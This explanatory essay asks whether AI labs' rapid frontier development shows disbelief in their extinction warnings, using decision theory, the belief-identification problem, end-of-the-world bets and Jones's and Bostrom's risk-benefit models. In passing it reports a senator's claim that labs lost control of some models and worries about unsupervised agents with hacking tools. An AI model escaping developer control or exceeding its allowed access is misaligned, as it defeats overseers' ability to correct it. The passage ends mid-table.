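# Why racing to the AI frontier is ambiguous evidence about belief in catastrophic risk

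## What do people infer from the race to build frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The chief executives of all three have signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI, and their companies continue to build more capable models about as fast as they can. Many people who learn of both facts conclude that the executives do not believe the warning, reasoning that executives who believed it would stop.

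The argument matters for policy as well as for judging the honesty of a few executives. Legislators have to decide how much weight to give warnings from people who, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) pointed out, work with new models weeks before the public sees them. The warnings may provide a good deal of information about those models if they are sincere, but none if they are not.

Racing here means developing frontier AI about as fast as one can, in order to lead or keep up with rivals, whether or not doing so is wise. Companies can race when going fast is not clearly good even for them. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares this to chess champions playing as hard as they like at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. A developer's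 risk belief is the probability that it privately gives to such a catastrophe. Outsiders cannot observe that probability and have only what the developer says and does to go on.

### The warnings and the pace

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, co-founders of xAI and the chief technology officer of Microsoft. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could have signed it sincerely.

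On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%, and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people. Axios also quoted their colleague Samuel Marks as saying that concern generally rises with seniority (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

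These estimates do not all cover the same outcomes. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human. Amodei's best-known figure, a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", covers a wider range of bad outcomes, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* noted that he focused more on the other 75%. Not everyone who builds AI shares the worry. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, regards any such estimate as a wild guess and thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

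Meanwhile, AI companies have kept building rapidly. Early in the year, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google planned to spend a total of about $650 billion in 2026, much of it on data centers. Amazon alone planned to spend about $200 billion, up from about $130 billion in 2025, Quartz reported. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September and announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, it announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI also said that its researchers were each running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, Fortune (2026) reported. There were some short safety halts during the year, but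 the work resumed.

### Three readings of the same facts

Some people infer that the builders do not believe their own warnings. J. P. Meyboom argues this in The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*. Amodei had published a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026, and he supports remedies that include transparency laws, research into how models work internally and progressive taxation. Meyboom considers these remedies reasonable but "not the response of someone who genuinely believes" that AI could destabilize civilization within a year or two. Another version of this view is that the warnings are advertising. Altman himself has called a rival's warnings "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

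Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why anyone would build it. Part of their answer is that many executives and engineers "don't really quite believe what they're saying." A person can assent to an argument and repeat it in public, yet not expect the outcome in the way one expects traffic when crossing a street. Their evidence is mostly tone. Before OpenAI existed, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime, and Yudkowsky and Soares hear none of the horror they think a person who expected that outcome would feel. They offer this explanation as a guess, but it shows that "belief" is ambiguous here, since someone could sincerely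 report a 20% risk and feel almost nothing about it.

The simpler claim, that the warnings are a pose, is hard to reconcile with testimony from people who have little reason to help the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that the corporate-stunt story is "demonstrably false" because researchers had these concerns decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed (transcript on openparliament.ca). That history doesn't show what any particular executive thinks now. Testimony from Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is more telling because he disagrees with the worried camp. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and thinks that working inside the companies distorts people's forecasts. Yet he reports that a substantial group of staff at the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, sincerely hold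 views like Coxon's. Lambert also expects AI to become superhuman in several fields, but someone can believe that AI will be powerful without believing that it will be dangerous.

Another reading is that the builders believe the warnings and are reckless. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on 10 August that their companies were "still racing ahead" after losing control of some of their own models. He quoted their earlier promises, including Anthropic's from 2023 to pause scaling if its safety procedures fell behind, and called the conduct "absurd, irresponsible and extremely dangerous." His letter relies on warnings from the companies' own scientists and does not accuse the companies of inventing the danger.

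The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also thinks the staff sincerely fear superintelligence, although he doubts that current methods can produce it. He sees the danger in one narrow kind of system, AI agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He thinks the companies could give these up with almost no loss of revenue, and guesses that they carry on because of a quasi-religious hope for what superintelligence will bring. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the risk with standards in civil engineering, where bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and even the low end is ten thousand times the bridge standard.

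The remaining reading is that the builders believe the warnings and think building is the best response. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke reports a common reaction to Coxon's post, that anyone who truly believed it "would be bombing datacenters" or at least not posting about it. He then explains why many researchers reason otherwise. They expect somebody to build superintelligent AI whatever they do. They think an AI strong enough to end humanity would also be strong enough to protect it, if its makers get its values right. Some also expect the first such system to improve itself so quickly that it could stop every rival project. A researcher who accepts all of this, and who trusts their own team more than the others, will work as fast as possible because they are frightened.

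Each of those steps is open to dispute, and a developer need not accept all of them. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a different reason, writing that the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defenses against dangerous AI from elsewhere. He also writes that racing "at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes, and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Anthropic's reply to the September warnings, which Israel Hayom (2026) printed, likewise defended building models with strong safeguards and asked for a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases together. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, reports that Hassabis has said he would support a pause if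 other companies and countries paused too. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* described the result as "not hypocrisy but a trap" in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, because stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least.

A rationale is a reason for racing that does not depend on thinking the risk is low. It may be a bad reason, and a developer may hold it partly because it is convenient, but a worried person who accepts it will still race. Unworried people can give the same reason. When the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", his stated fear was of China pulling ahead. A developer giving that reason is therefore weak evidence that the developer is afraid of AI.

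### How much should the sight of racing change an observer's mind?

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is worried about catastrophe, then sees the developer race. How much the observer should change that estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of unworried developers who would race divided by the share of worried developers who would.

Suppose that 100 of 200 developers are worried about catastrophic risk and 100 are not. Nearly all the unworried developers, 95 of them, race because they see money to be made and no great danger. Eighty of the worried ones also race, because they accept some rationale for doing so or are reckless. That makes 175 developers racing, of whom 95, or about 54%, are unworried. Learning that a developer is racing therefore raises an observer's estimate of the chance that it is unworried from 50% to about 54%.

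If only 20 of the 100 worried developers would race, 95 of the 115 racers would be unworried, or about 83%. Racing would then be strong evidence of disbelief, even though the conduct is the same as before. The table below varies only the share of worried developers who race.

| Worried developers who would race | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that a racing developer is unworried |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 50% |
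| 80% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 83% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% |

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the starting point matters too. Suppose an observer already thought, perhaps from private conversations, that there was only a 20% chance of the developer being unworried. A ratio of 1.2 would raise that estimate to 23%, and a ratio of 4.8 would raise it to 54%.

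An action is strong evidence of a developer's beliefs when developers with one belief are several times as likely to take it as developers with another. Racing may be weak evidence even if holding back is strong evidence. Suppose 95% of unworried developers and 80% of worried ones race. Worried developers are then four times as likely to hold back, at 20% compared with 5%. An observer who starts out 50% confident that a developer is worried should drop to about 46% after seeing it race, but rise to 80% after seeing it hold back.

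"If they believed it, they would stop" is thus a claim about the left-hand column of the table. It means that only a small share of worried developers would race. People who make the argument seldom defend that figure, and they can't get it from watching the companies race, because they need it to interpret the racing. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some support for a low figure. They say that the people who really understood the threat did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them had found some way to convince themselves that things would be fine. But they also describe engineers who grow used to enormous risks, or who think that their own work hardly changes the odds and that the pay is good. Those engineers are worried and racing, and the more of them there are, the larger the share of worried developers who race.

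Calling the companies both insincere and reckless raises the same difficulty. A developer is reckless in Sanders's sense only if it sees the danger and proceeds anyway. If such developers are common, racing is poor evidence that a developer does not see the danger. This difficulty appears within a paragraph of Meyboom's essay, where Meyboom infers disbelief from Amodei's modest proposals and then writes that everyone in the race understands the dangers and none of them can risk stopping.

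Outside the industry, too, people often hold alarming beliefs about AI without acting alarmed. In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Voters are only partly comparable to AI executives, since a voter can do little about AI and a chief executive can do a great deal. Coxon and Hubinger are a closer comparison. They worked at the same company and publicly agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed.

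## Why can a choice alone not reveal a belief about risk?

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but chose differently. Two people can also make the same choice when one thinks the danger is ten times greater than the other does. Economists have studied this problem since the 1950s, often with insurance and medical decisions in mind, and they can say fairly precisely what an observer learns from someone's choice.

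The standard model of choice under uncertainty is expected utility. A person lists the ways the world might turn out, called states. For each option, they multiply how good or bad the result would be in each state (its utility) by the probability of that state, then add up the products. They choose the option with the highest total. Real people are less consistent, and an executive who repeats a probability without feeling it, as Yudkowsky and Soares suspect some do, may not fit the model at all. But the model makes it easier to infer beliefs from conduct, because it assumes that people act consistently on what they believe.

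Even under that assumption, as Manski (2004) pointed out in *Measuring Expectations*, an observed choice may fit many combinations of expectations and preferences. One of his illustrations is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. Manski worked out what six types of proposer would do, combining two aims with three expectations about the other player. With $100 to split, they would offer these amounts:

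| What the proposer expects | Wants the most money for themselves | Cares equally about both players' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Even a tiny offer has a 50% chance of acceptance, rising to certainty at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| The chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| The chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty only at $100 | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer $50. An experimenter who sees that offer can't tell a fair-minded proposer from a selfish one who is afraid of a refusal.

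Manski found a similar problem in research on schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what a degree will earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care about earnings. The wrong assumption about beliefs leads to a false conclusion about values. People who say that AI developers would stop if they believed their own warnings can make the reverse mistake, because they assume the developers' values and infer their beliefs.

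Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities. Economists long resisted this because, as Manski (2017) recalled in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, the profession taught its students to believe "what people do, not what they say." Asking works best when respondents have little to gain from a false answer, as when a survey asks workers how likely they are to lose their jobs. AI executives have already given their probabilities in public, and the dispute is about whether to believe them.

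### The formal result

Write μ(s) for the probability that a person gives to state s, and u(s) for the utility of an option's result in that state. The option's expected utility is the sum of μ(s)·u(s) over all the states. Now take any other belief μ′ that gives every state some chance, and rescale the utilities so that u′(s) = [μ(s)/μ′(s)]·u(s). Then

Σ μ′(s)·u′(s) = Σ μ′(s)·[μ(s)/μ′(s)]·u(s) = Σ μ(s)·u(s).

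Every option has the same total under both descriptions, so a person with belief μ and utility u ranks all the options exactly as a person with μ′ and u′ does. Tsakas (2023) concludes in *Belief identification by proxy* that even a complete record of someone's preferences among such options would not settle what they believe. This is called the identification problem, because the observed conduct fits several combinations of beliefs and values and cannot show which one the person has. The Belgian economist Drèze, who began working on the problem in his 1958 doctoral thesis, explains that probabilities and utilities enter the calculation only as products, so an observer can recover each product but not the two numbers that were multiplied.

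A founder with no rivals is deciding whether to build frontier AI, which will turn out either well or catastrophically. Not building has a utility of zero. One such founder puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and assigns a utility of 1 to success and −30 to catastrophe. Another puts the chance at 20%. For this second founder, the formula gives a utility of 0.98/0.80 = 1.225 for success and (0.02/0.20) × −30 = −3 for catastrophe. Catastrophe therefore counts about 2.45 times as heavily as success for the second founder, compared with 30 times for the first. The table also includes a slower program that gives up 40% of the gains and avoids a third of the harm.

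| Option | Founder who believes 2% | Founder who believes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 30 = 0.38 | 0.80 × 1.225 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.38 |
| Build more slowly | 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.19 | 0.80 × 0.735 − 0.20 × 2 = 0.19 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

Both founders race. If slow programs improved, both would switch to one at the same point. An observer could offer them a hundred more options and still couldn't tell them apart if none of those options changed the odds of catastrophe.

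Racing alone supports only the conclusion that the odds a developer assigns to catastrophe, multiplied by its weight, come to less than one. An observer can infer more about the developer's beliefs by ruling out some values. Many people would say that nobody decent counts the end of humanity as only two and a half times as bad as success is good, and an observer who can rule out such values can also rule out the beliefs that go with them. This is a legitimate way to argue, but it depends on a claim about what developers value, including how much they expect success to bring. Whether the hoped-for benefits could justify a serious risk is a separate question.

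*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) argues that identifying someone's beliefs matters because people often want to know them for purposes other than predicting that person's choices. Some theorists used to think it didn't matter, the paper reports, because a theory of choice only has to predict choices, and all the rescaled descriptions predict them equally well. But an investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to decide on the investor's own purchases, without caring whether the expert will buy a house. Legislators are in much the same position as that investor when they weigh developers' warnings.

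### When money is worth more in one state than another

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book is the foundation of the modern theory, avoided the problem by assuming that a given sum of money is worth the same to a person in every state of the world. Under that assumption, a person's bets show what probabilities they assign to those states. The assumption fails when utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of money or success depends on which state comes about.

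Tsakas illustrates the failure with a woman whose husband is paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness, and may or may not recover within a year. She can buy insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed, and she is indifferent about whether to buy it. If she buys it, she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he doesn't. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her in both cases will conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she may value money far more if he is well and they can enjoy it together. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, her indifference means that she thinks he has only a 10% chance.

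Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Savage in a letter, later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Savage admitted in his reply that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), by the philosopher Jean Baccelli, explores variations on Aumann's example of a man whose wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one version, the husband would renounce worldly things if she died and would then prefer less money to more, so he avoids any bet that pays on her death. Someone who applied Savage's method to his bets would conclude that he thinks her death less likely than an impossible event, although he gives it a chance of one in three.

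A founder whose fortune is in company shares resembles the woman with the insurance policy. The founder has in effect bet heavily on AI going well, perhaps out of confidence that it will, or perhaps because a fortune is only worth having if it does.

### Why extinction is the hardest case

Baccelli also describes a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win an election, and who thinks his victory would be so disastrous that she would no longer care about money. She will therefore bet everything on his opponent, and an observer who copies her bets will lose money if her prediction is right.

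For extinction, her attitude is correct, because nobody would be alive to spend the winnings. Suppose a bet pays any amount if humanity dies out and costs $1 if it survives. Its expected value is p × 0 − (1 − p) × $1, where p is the probability of extinction. This is negative for every p below one, so someone who puts extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% will both refuse the bet, however large the prize.

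The same reasoning limits what an observer can learn from investments. If shares, bonds and houses would all become worthless together, fear of extinction gives nobody a reason to sell one and buy another, so an AI company's share price can be high even if its investors are frightened. Saving is slightly more informative, since people who may not live to spend their money have less reason to save it, but so do people who expect AI to make everyone rich. A large salary is attractive at almost any level of belief in the risk, because a researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2030 can still spend a 2027 salary in 2027. Taking the job may, however, be evidence about the researcher's conscience.

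None of this applies to disasters that leave people alive and money in use. Bets on whether an AI system will cause a certain amount of damage by a certain date can work quite well if the bettors don't have too much else at stake.

### A bet that pays the pessimist first

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the fear of AI fanciful, made a bet with Yudkowsky that partly solves the problem of collecting on a prediction of human extinction. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore use the money before any catastrophe, and if Caplan wins, he collects while money is still useful.

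Caplan wrote that he saw the arrangement mainly as a bet that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would stay below 5.5% a year, because at that rate he could have doubled his money by 2030 without betting. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in a comment on the post how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage if the world ends.

Sumner's objection matters because an observer can't infer Yudkowsky's beliefs from the bet without knowing how patient he is. Suppose he cared only about the money. If a dollar in 2030 was worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, he should have accepted only if he put the chance of the world ending above 50%. If he discounted future money by 3% a year, he should have accepted at any chance above about 27%. If he discounted it by more than 5.5% a year, he should have accepted even if he saw no chance of the world ending. This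 is the identification problem again, with patience in place of the weight on catastrophe.

Yudkowsky warned readers against drawing much from his bet with Caplan. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he explained that he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world. A commenter on the same post described another bet. The commenter paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives it. Normal interest rates don't explain a hundredfold repayment, so these terms are better evidence that Yudkowsky thinks survival is unlikely in that case, although $10 is a very small stake.

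By 2026, one person, Greg Colbourn, had copied the 2017 bet. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that he accepted $250 from Caplan and will owe $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Because the money doubles in under four years, he is paying a real interest rate of at least about 19% a year. Participants in the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, a forum post about a larger bet, mentioned loans backed by cryptocurrency at around 10%. Someone who agrees to pay 19% when such loans are available probably expects not to repay, or else wants the publicity. The discussion also showed why such bets are hard to arrange. An optimist wants security in case the pessimist spends the money and cannot repay, but a pessimist who locks up $2 to receive $1 has less to spend before the end than if they had not bet.

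Caplan argues that sincere pessimists would borrow massively to enjoy their last few years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of doom within a few years, but it has little force against most worried people in the AI industry, whose estimates are much lower. Hubinger's, for example, was above 10% within ten years. A 10% chance of never having to repay a ten-year loan is worth about one percentage point a year off the interest rate. That might persuade someone to pay off a mortgage more slowly, but it would be foolish to borrow as much as possible with a 90% chance of having to repay it.

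### Watching what people do to change the odds

A person who fears extinction has no reason to bet on it but plenty of reason to make it less likely. Drèze's repair uses this incentive to reduce the risk. Drèze and Rustichini's *State-dependent utility and decision theory* uses the term "games against nature" for situations in which people can only react to events. In those situations, observable choices don't identify the probabilities people assign to the events. Choices can help identify those probabilities when people can influence the events.

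Drèze's example is a sailor about to cross from Bermuda to the Azores with a storm building. The sailor might have a safe crossing, suffer minor damage or lose the mast. Bets on these outcomes would not separate the sailor's probabilities from the value of money in each case. But the sailor can also take on a volunteer crew, which makes losing the mast less likely. Whether the sailor does so depends on how much worse losing the mast would be than suffering minor damage, which the bets didn't reveal.

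The two founders agreed about every option in the table, but they would value safety measures differently. For a measure that cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the founder who believes the risk is 2% would give up as much as 31% of the gains from success, while the founder who believes it is 20% would give up only about 4%. The first founder would give up more because they dread catastrophe more, so each point of risk matters more to them. If the measure instead halved the risk, whatever it is, the first founder would still give up 31%, but the second would now give up 38%.

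An observer can learn a good deal about a founder's view of the risk from how much the founder will spend on safety, but only if the observer also knows how much the founder thinks the spending will help. A company might spend heavily because it thinks the risk is large or because it thinks safety work is very effective. A company that spends little might be unworried, or it might have concluded that nothing it can afford would make much difference.

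Drèze's method can separate probabilities from utilities completely only if the person has enough independent ways of shifting the odds to cover all the states, and he expects most situations to fail this condition. The sailor's case has three states and only two actions, so Drèze has to add a weather forecast to complete the separation. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) raises a deeper objection. When people can influence an event, their bets reflect their beliefs about their own powers as well as about the world. A manager may bet confidently on an employee's promotion because she will decide it.

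That objection applies closely to AI companies. A developer may behave confidently because it thinks AI is not very dangerous, or because it thinks AI is very dangerous in other people's hands but that its own team can make it safe. The difference matters a great deal to a legislator. Still, this repair comes closest to something outsiders can observe. Companies choose how long to test a model, whether to delay it and how many people to assign to safety, and some tests of their conduct build on such choices.

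### Watching how choices respond to new information

Another approach keeps the odds fixed and changes what people know. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves that an observer can recover both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other. If the observer knows how the information relates to the truth, one source is enough. Lu has in mind decisions such as hiring, lending and medical advice.

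The two founders show why "how often" matters. Suppose a safety test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. After an alarm, one founder's estimate of catastrophe rises from 2% to about 7.5%, and the other's rises from 20% to 50%. Both then stop building. Without an alarm, both carry on. They would also respond alike to any other result, because the same evidence multiplies both founders' odds by the same factor. A single halt after an alarm would show that neither founder is indifferent to the danger, but not which founder thinks catastrophe is more likely.

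The two founders differ in how often they expect the alarm to go off. The founder who puts the risk at 2% expects it 21% of the time, and the founder who puts it at 20% expects it 32% of the time. An observer who watched several hundred such decisions could compare those figures with how often founders actually stopped, but would also have to assume that the founders' expectations were right on average.

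An observer might manage this with a bank, which makes thousands of similar lending decisions. A frontier developer releases only a handful of major models a year, each different from the last, and nobody can observe a long series of extinctions and near misses. The method might suit smaller, more frequent decisions inside a company, such as whether reviewers let an AI agent proceed with a risky task, but it would then measure beliefs about ordinary accidents. For rare events, it seems more practical to follow Manski (2017), who urges researchers to measure how people revise their stated expectations after an unexpected shock. A company could survey its staff anonymously before and after a serious incident, although outsiders would depend on the company to publish the answers.

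### Betting on something in which the person has no stake

Tsakas himself proposes asking about a different event, which he calls a proxy. The woman's paralyzed husband might, for example, enter a trial of a promising drug. She knows that he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, but not which he got. She cares very much whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she no longer cares which treatment he had. She can therefore bet honestly on the treatment, both if he recovers and if he doesn't.

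Suppose her bets show that she would put the chance that he got the drug at 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, those figures must average to the known 50%. She must therefore put his chance of recovery at 25%, since 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. That 25% includes any benefit she expects from the drug. She expects a fifth of recoveries to happen on the placebo, which is 5% of all cases. He gets the placebo in 50% of all cases, so her estimate of his chance of recovering without the drug is 5/50, or 10%.

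The method assumes that she has no separate stake in the treatment, that the placebo doesn't change her view of his chances, and that she accepts the official 50%. Her choices can't confirm any of these assumptions. The treatment must also be related to recovery, or her answers would be uninformative. Baccelli (2015) argues that any complete solution must use more than choices. Tsakas uses only choices, but he needs an observer with enough common sense to pick a suitable proxy. For example, if no trial is under way, he suggests telling her that a doctor has predicted recovery and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan.

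*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) describes an easier test, which checks only whether a stated probability is too high or too low. For example, a Democrat first states the chance that the Democratic candidate will win, with a prize that rewards accuracy. The experimenter then offers a choice of two coin tosses. In the first, either the respondent wins a prize and the Democratic campaign receives a donation, or neither happens. In the second, either the respondent wins the prize or the campaign receives the donation, but not both. A respondent who picks the first would rather have money when a Democratic victory is more likely, so the stated probability was too high.

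Versions of these tests could work at an AI company for harms that people would survive. Tsakas suggests using a proxy to learn how many patients a pharmaceutical chief executive really expects a drug to cure, and it seems feasible to ask a similar question about how often AI agents will cause serious accidents. The method is harder to apply to extinction because it requires a bet that pays out in each state, and nobody would be alive to collect if humanity went extinct.

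Even so, bets that pay only if humanity survives can give a minimum figure for the risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a powerful model gets an extra safety measure, and the founder doesn't know the result. The founder is offered a bet on the toss, with all payments made in ten years. A founder who thinks extinction is impossible will put the chance that the model got the measure at 50%. Another founder might expect a 20% chance of extinction without the measure and none with it. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have the measure and all of them survive, while 40 of the other 50 survive. The bet matters only in the 90 surviving worlds, so this founder should bet as though the chance were 50 in 90, or about 56%.

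In general, if the founder bets as though the chance were *a*, the founder's probability of extinction must be at least 1 − 0.5/*a*. Here that minimum is 10%, the average of 20% and zero. Unlike in Caplan's bet, the founder's patience makes no difference, because both sides pay on the same date. Few companies would let a coin decide whether a dangerous model got a safety measure. A more realistic proxy might be which of two outside teams tested a model, if the company assigned the teams at random and didn't tell the executive placing the bet.

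## Could the hoped-for benefits justify a risk the developer takes seriously?

A founder can take the risk of extinction seriously and still build if the expected benefits are large enough. Those benefits might include cures for the diseases that will otherwise kill most people now alive. An economist and a philosopher have each worked out how much risk such benefits could justify. Both assume that a single decision-maker, with no rivals, chooses whether the world gets advanced AI.

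### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the chance that everyone dies. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year of use and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity each year. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% risk is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI is worthwhile. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and in this model society should switch the AI off immediately.

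As people get richer, staying alive becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, so even at a 1% annual risk of extinction they should eventually stop running the AI. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the accumulated risk is 4%.

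Jones made up the annual risks for illustration. His fuller model doesn't need them, because it has a single, immediate risk of extinction and he solves for the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. He discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births. These are the cut-offs:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
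|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row is easy to reproduce. Set the well-being of death at 0 and that of an average American year at 6, which puts the ceiling at 7. Total well-being is then the discounted value of living at the ceiling forever, minus a shortfall that shrinks as people get richer:

- Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 350 − 25 = 325
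- With AI and 10% growth: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7
- With AI, 10% growth and half the mortality: 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458

The 0.02 is the discount rate plus the death rate. Building is worthwhile if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325. The required chance of survival is therefore 325/341.7, or 95.1%, which makes the highest acceptable risk 4.9%. If AI also halves mortality, the required chance falls to 325/458, or 71%, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%.

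Infinite wealth could lift the total only from 325 to 350, because the average American is already near the ceiling. Longer lives add whole years close to that ceiling, which does not limit the number of years. A founder who expects AI mainly to make people rich should therefore refuse a 10% risk of extinction unless γ is close to 1, while one who expects it to double lifespans could accept a risk of more than 25%.

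Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people think extinction is much worse. The cut-offs also compare building AI with never building it, and leave out the option of making it safer first, which can be worth a great deal. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) points out that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies paying $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. So a founder who would accept a 29% risk if there were no alternative should still spend heavily to reduce it to 28%.

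### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths.

His calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy whenever the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the cut-off falls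 to 33%.

Waiting may be better than either if safety research reduces the risk over time. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts it to 45%, a gain of five percentage points. The cost is a 2.5% chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that had a 50% chance of going well, or about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. At a risk of 20%, another year gains two points and costs two, so it is about time to launch. Bostrom's exact results for several starting risks include these:

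| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
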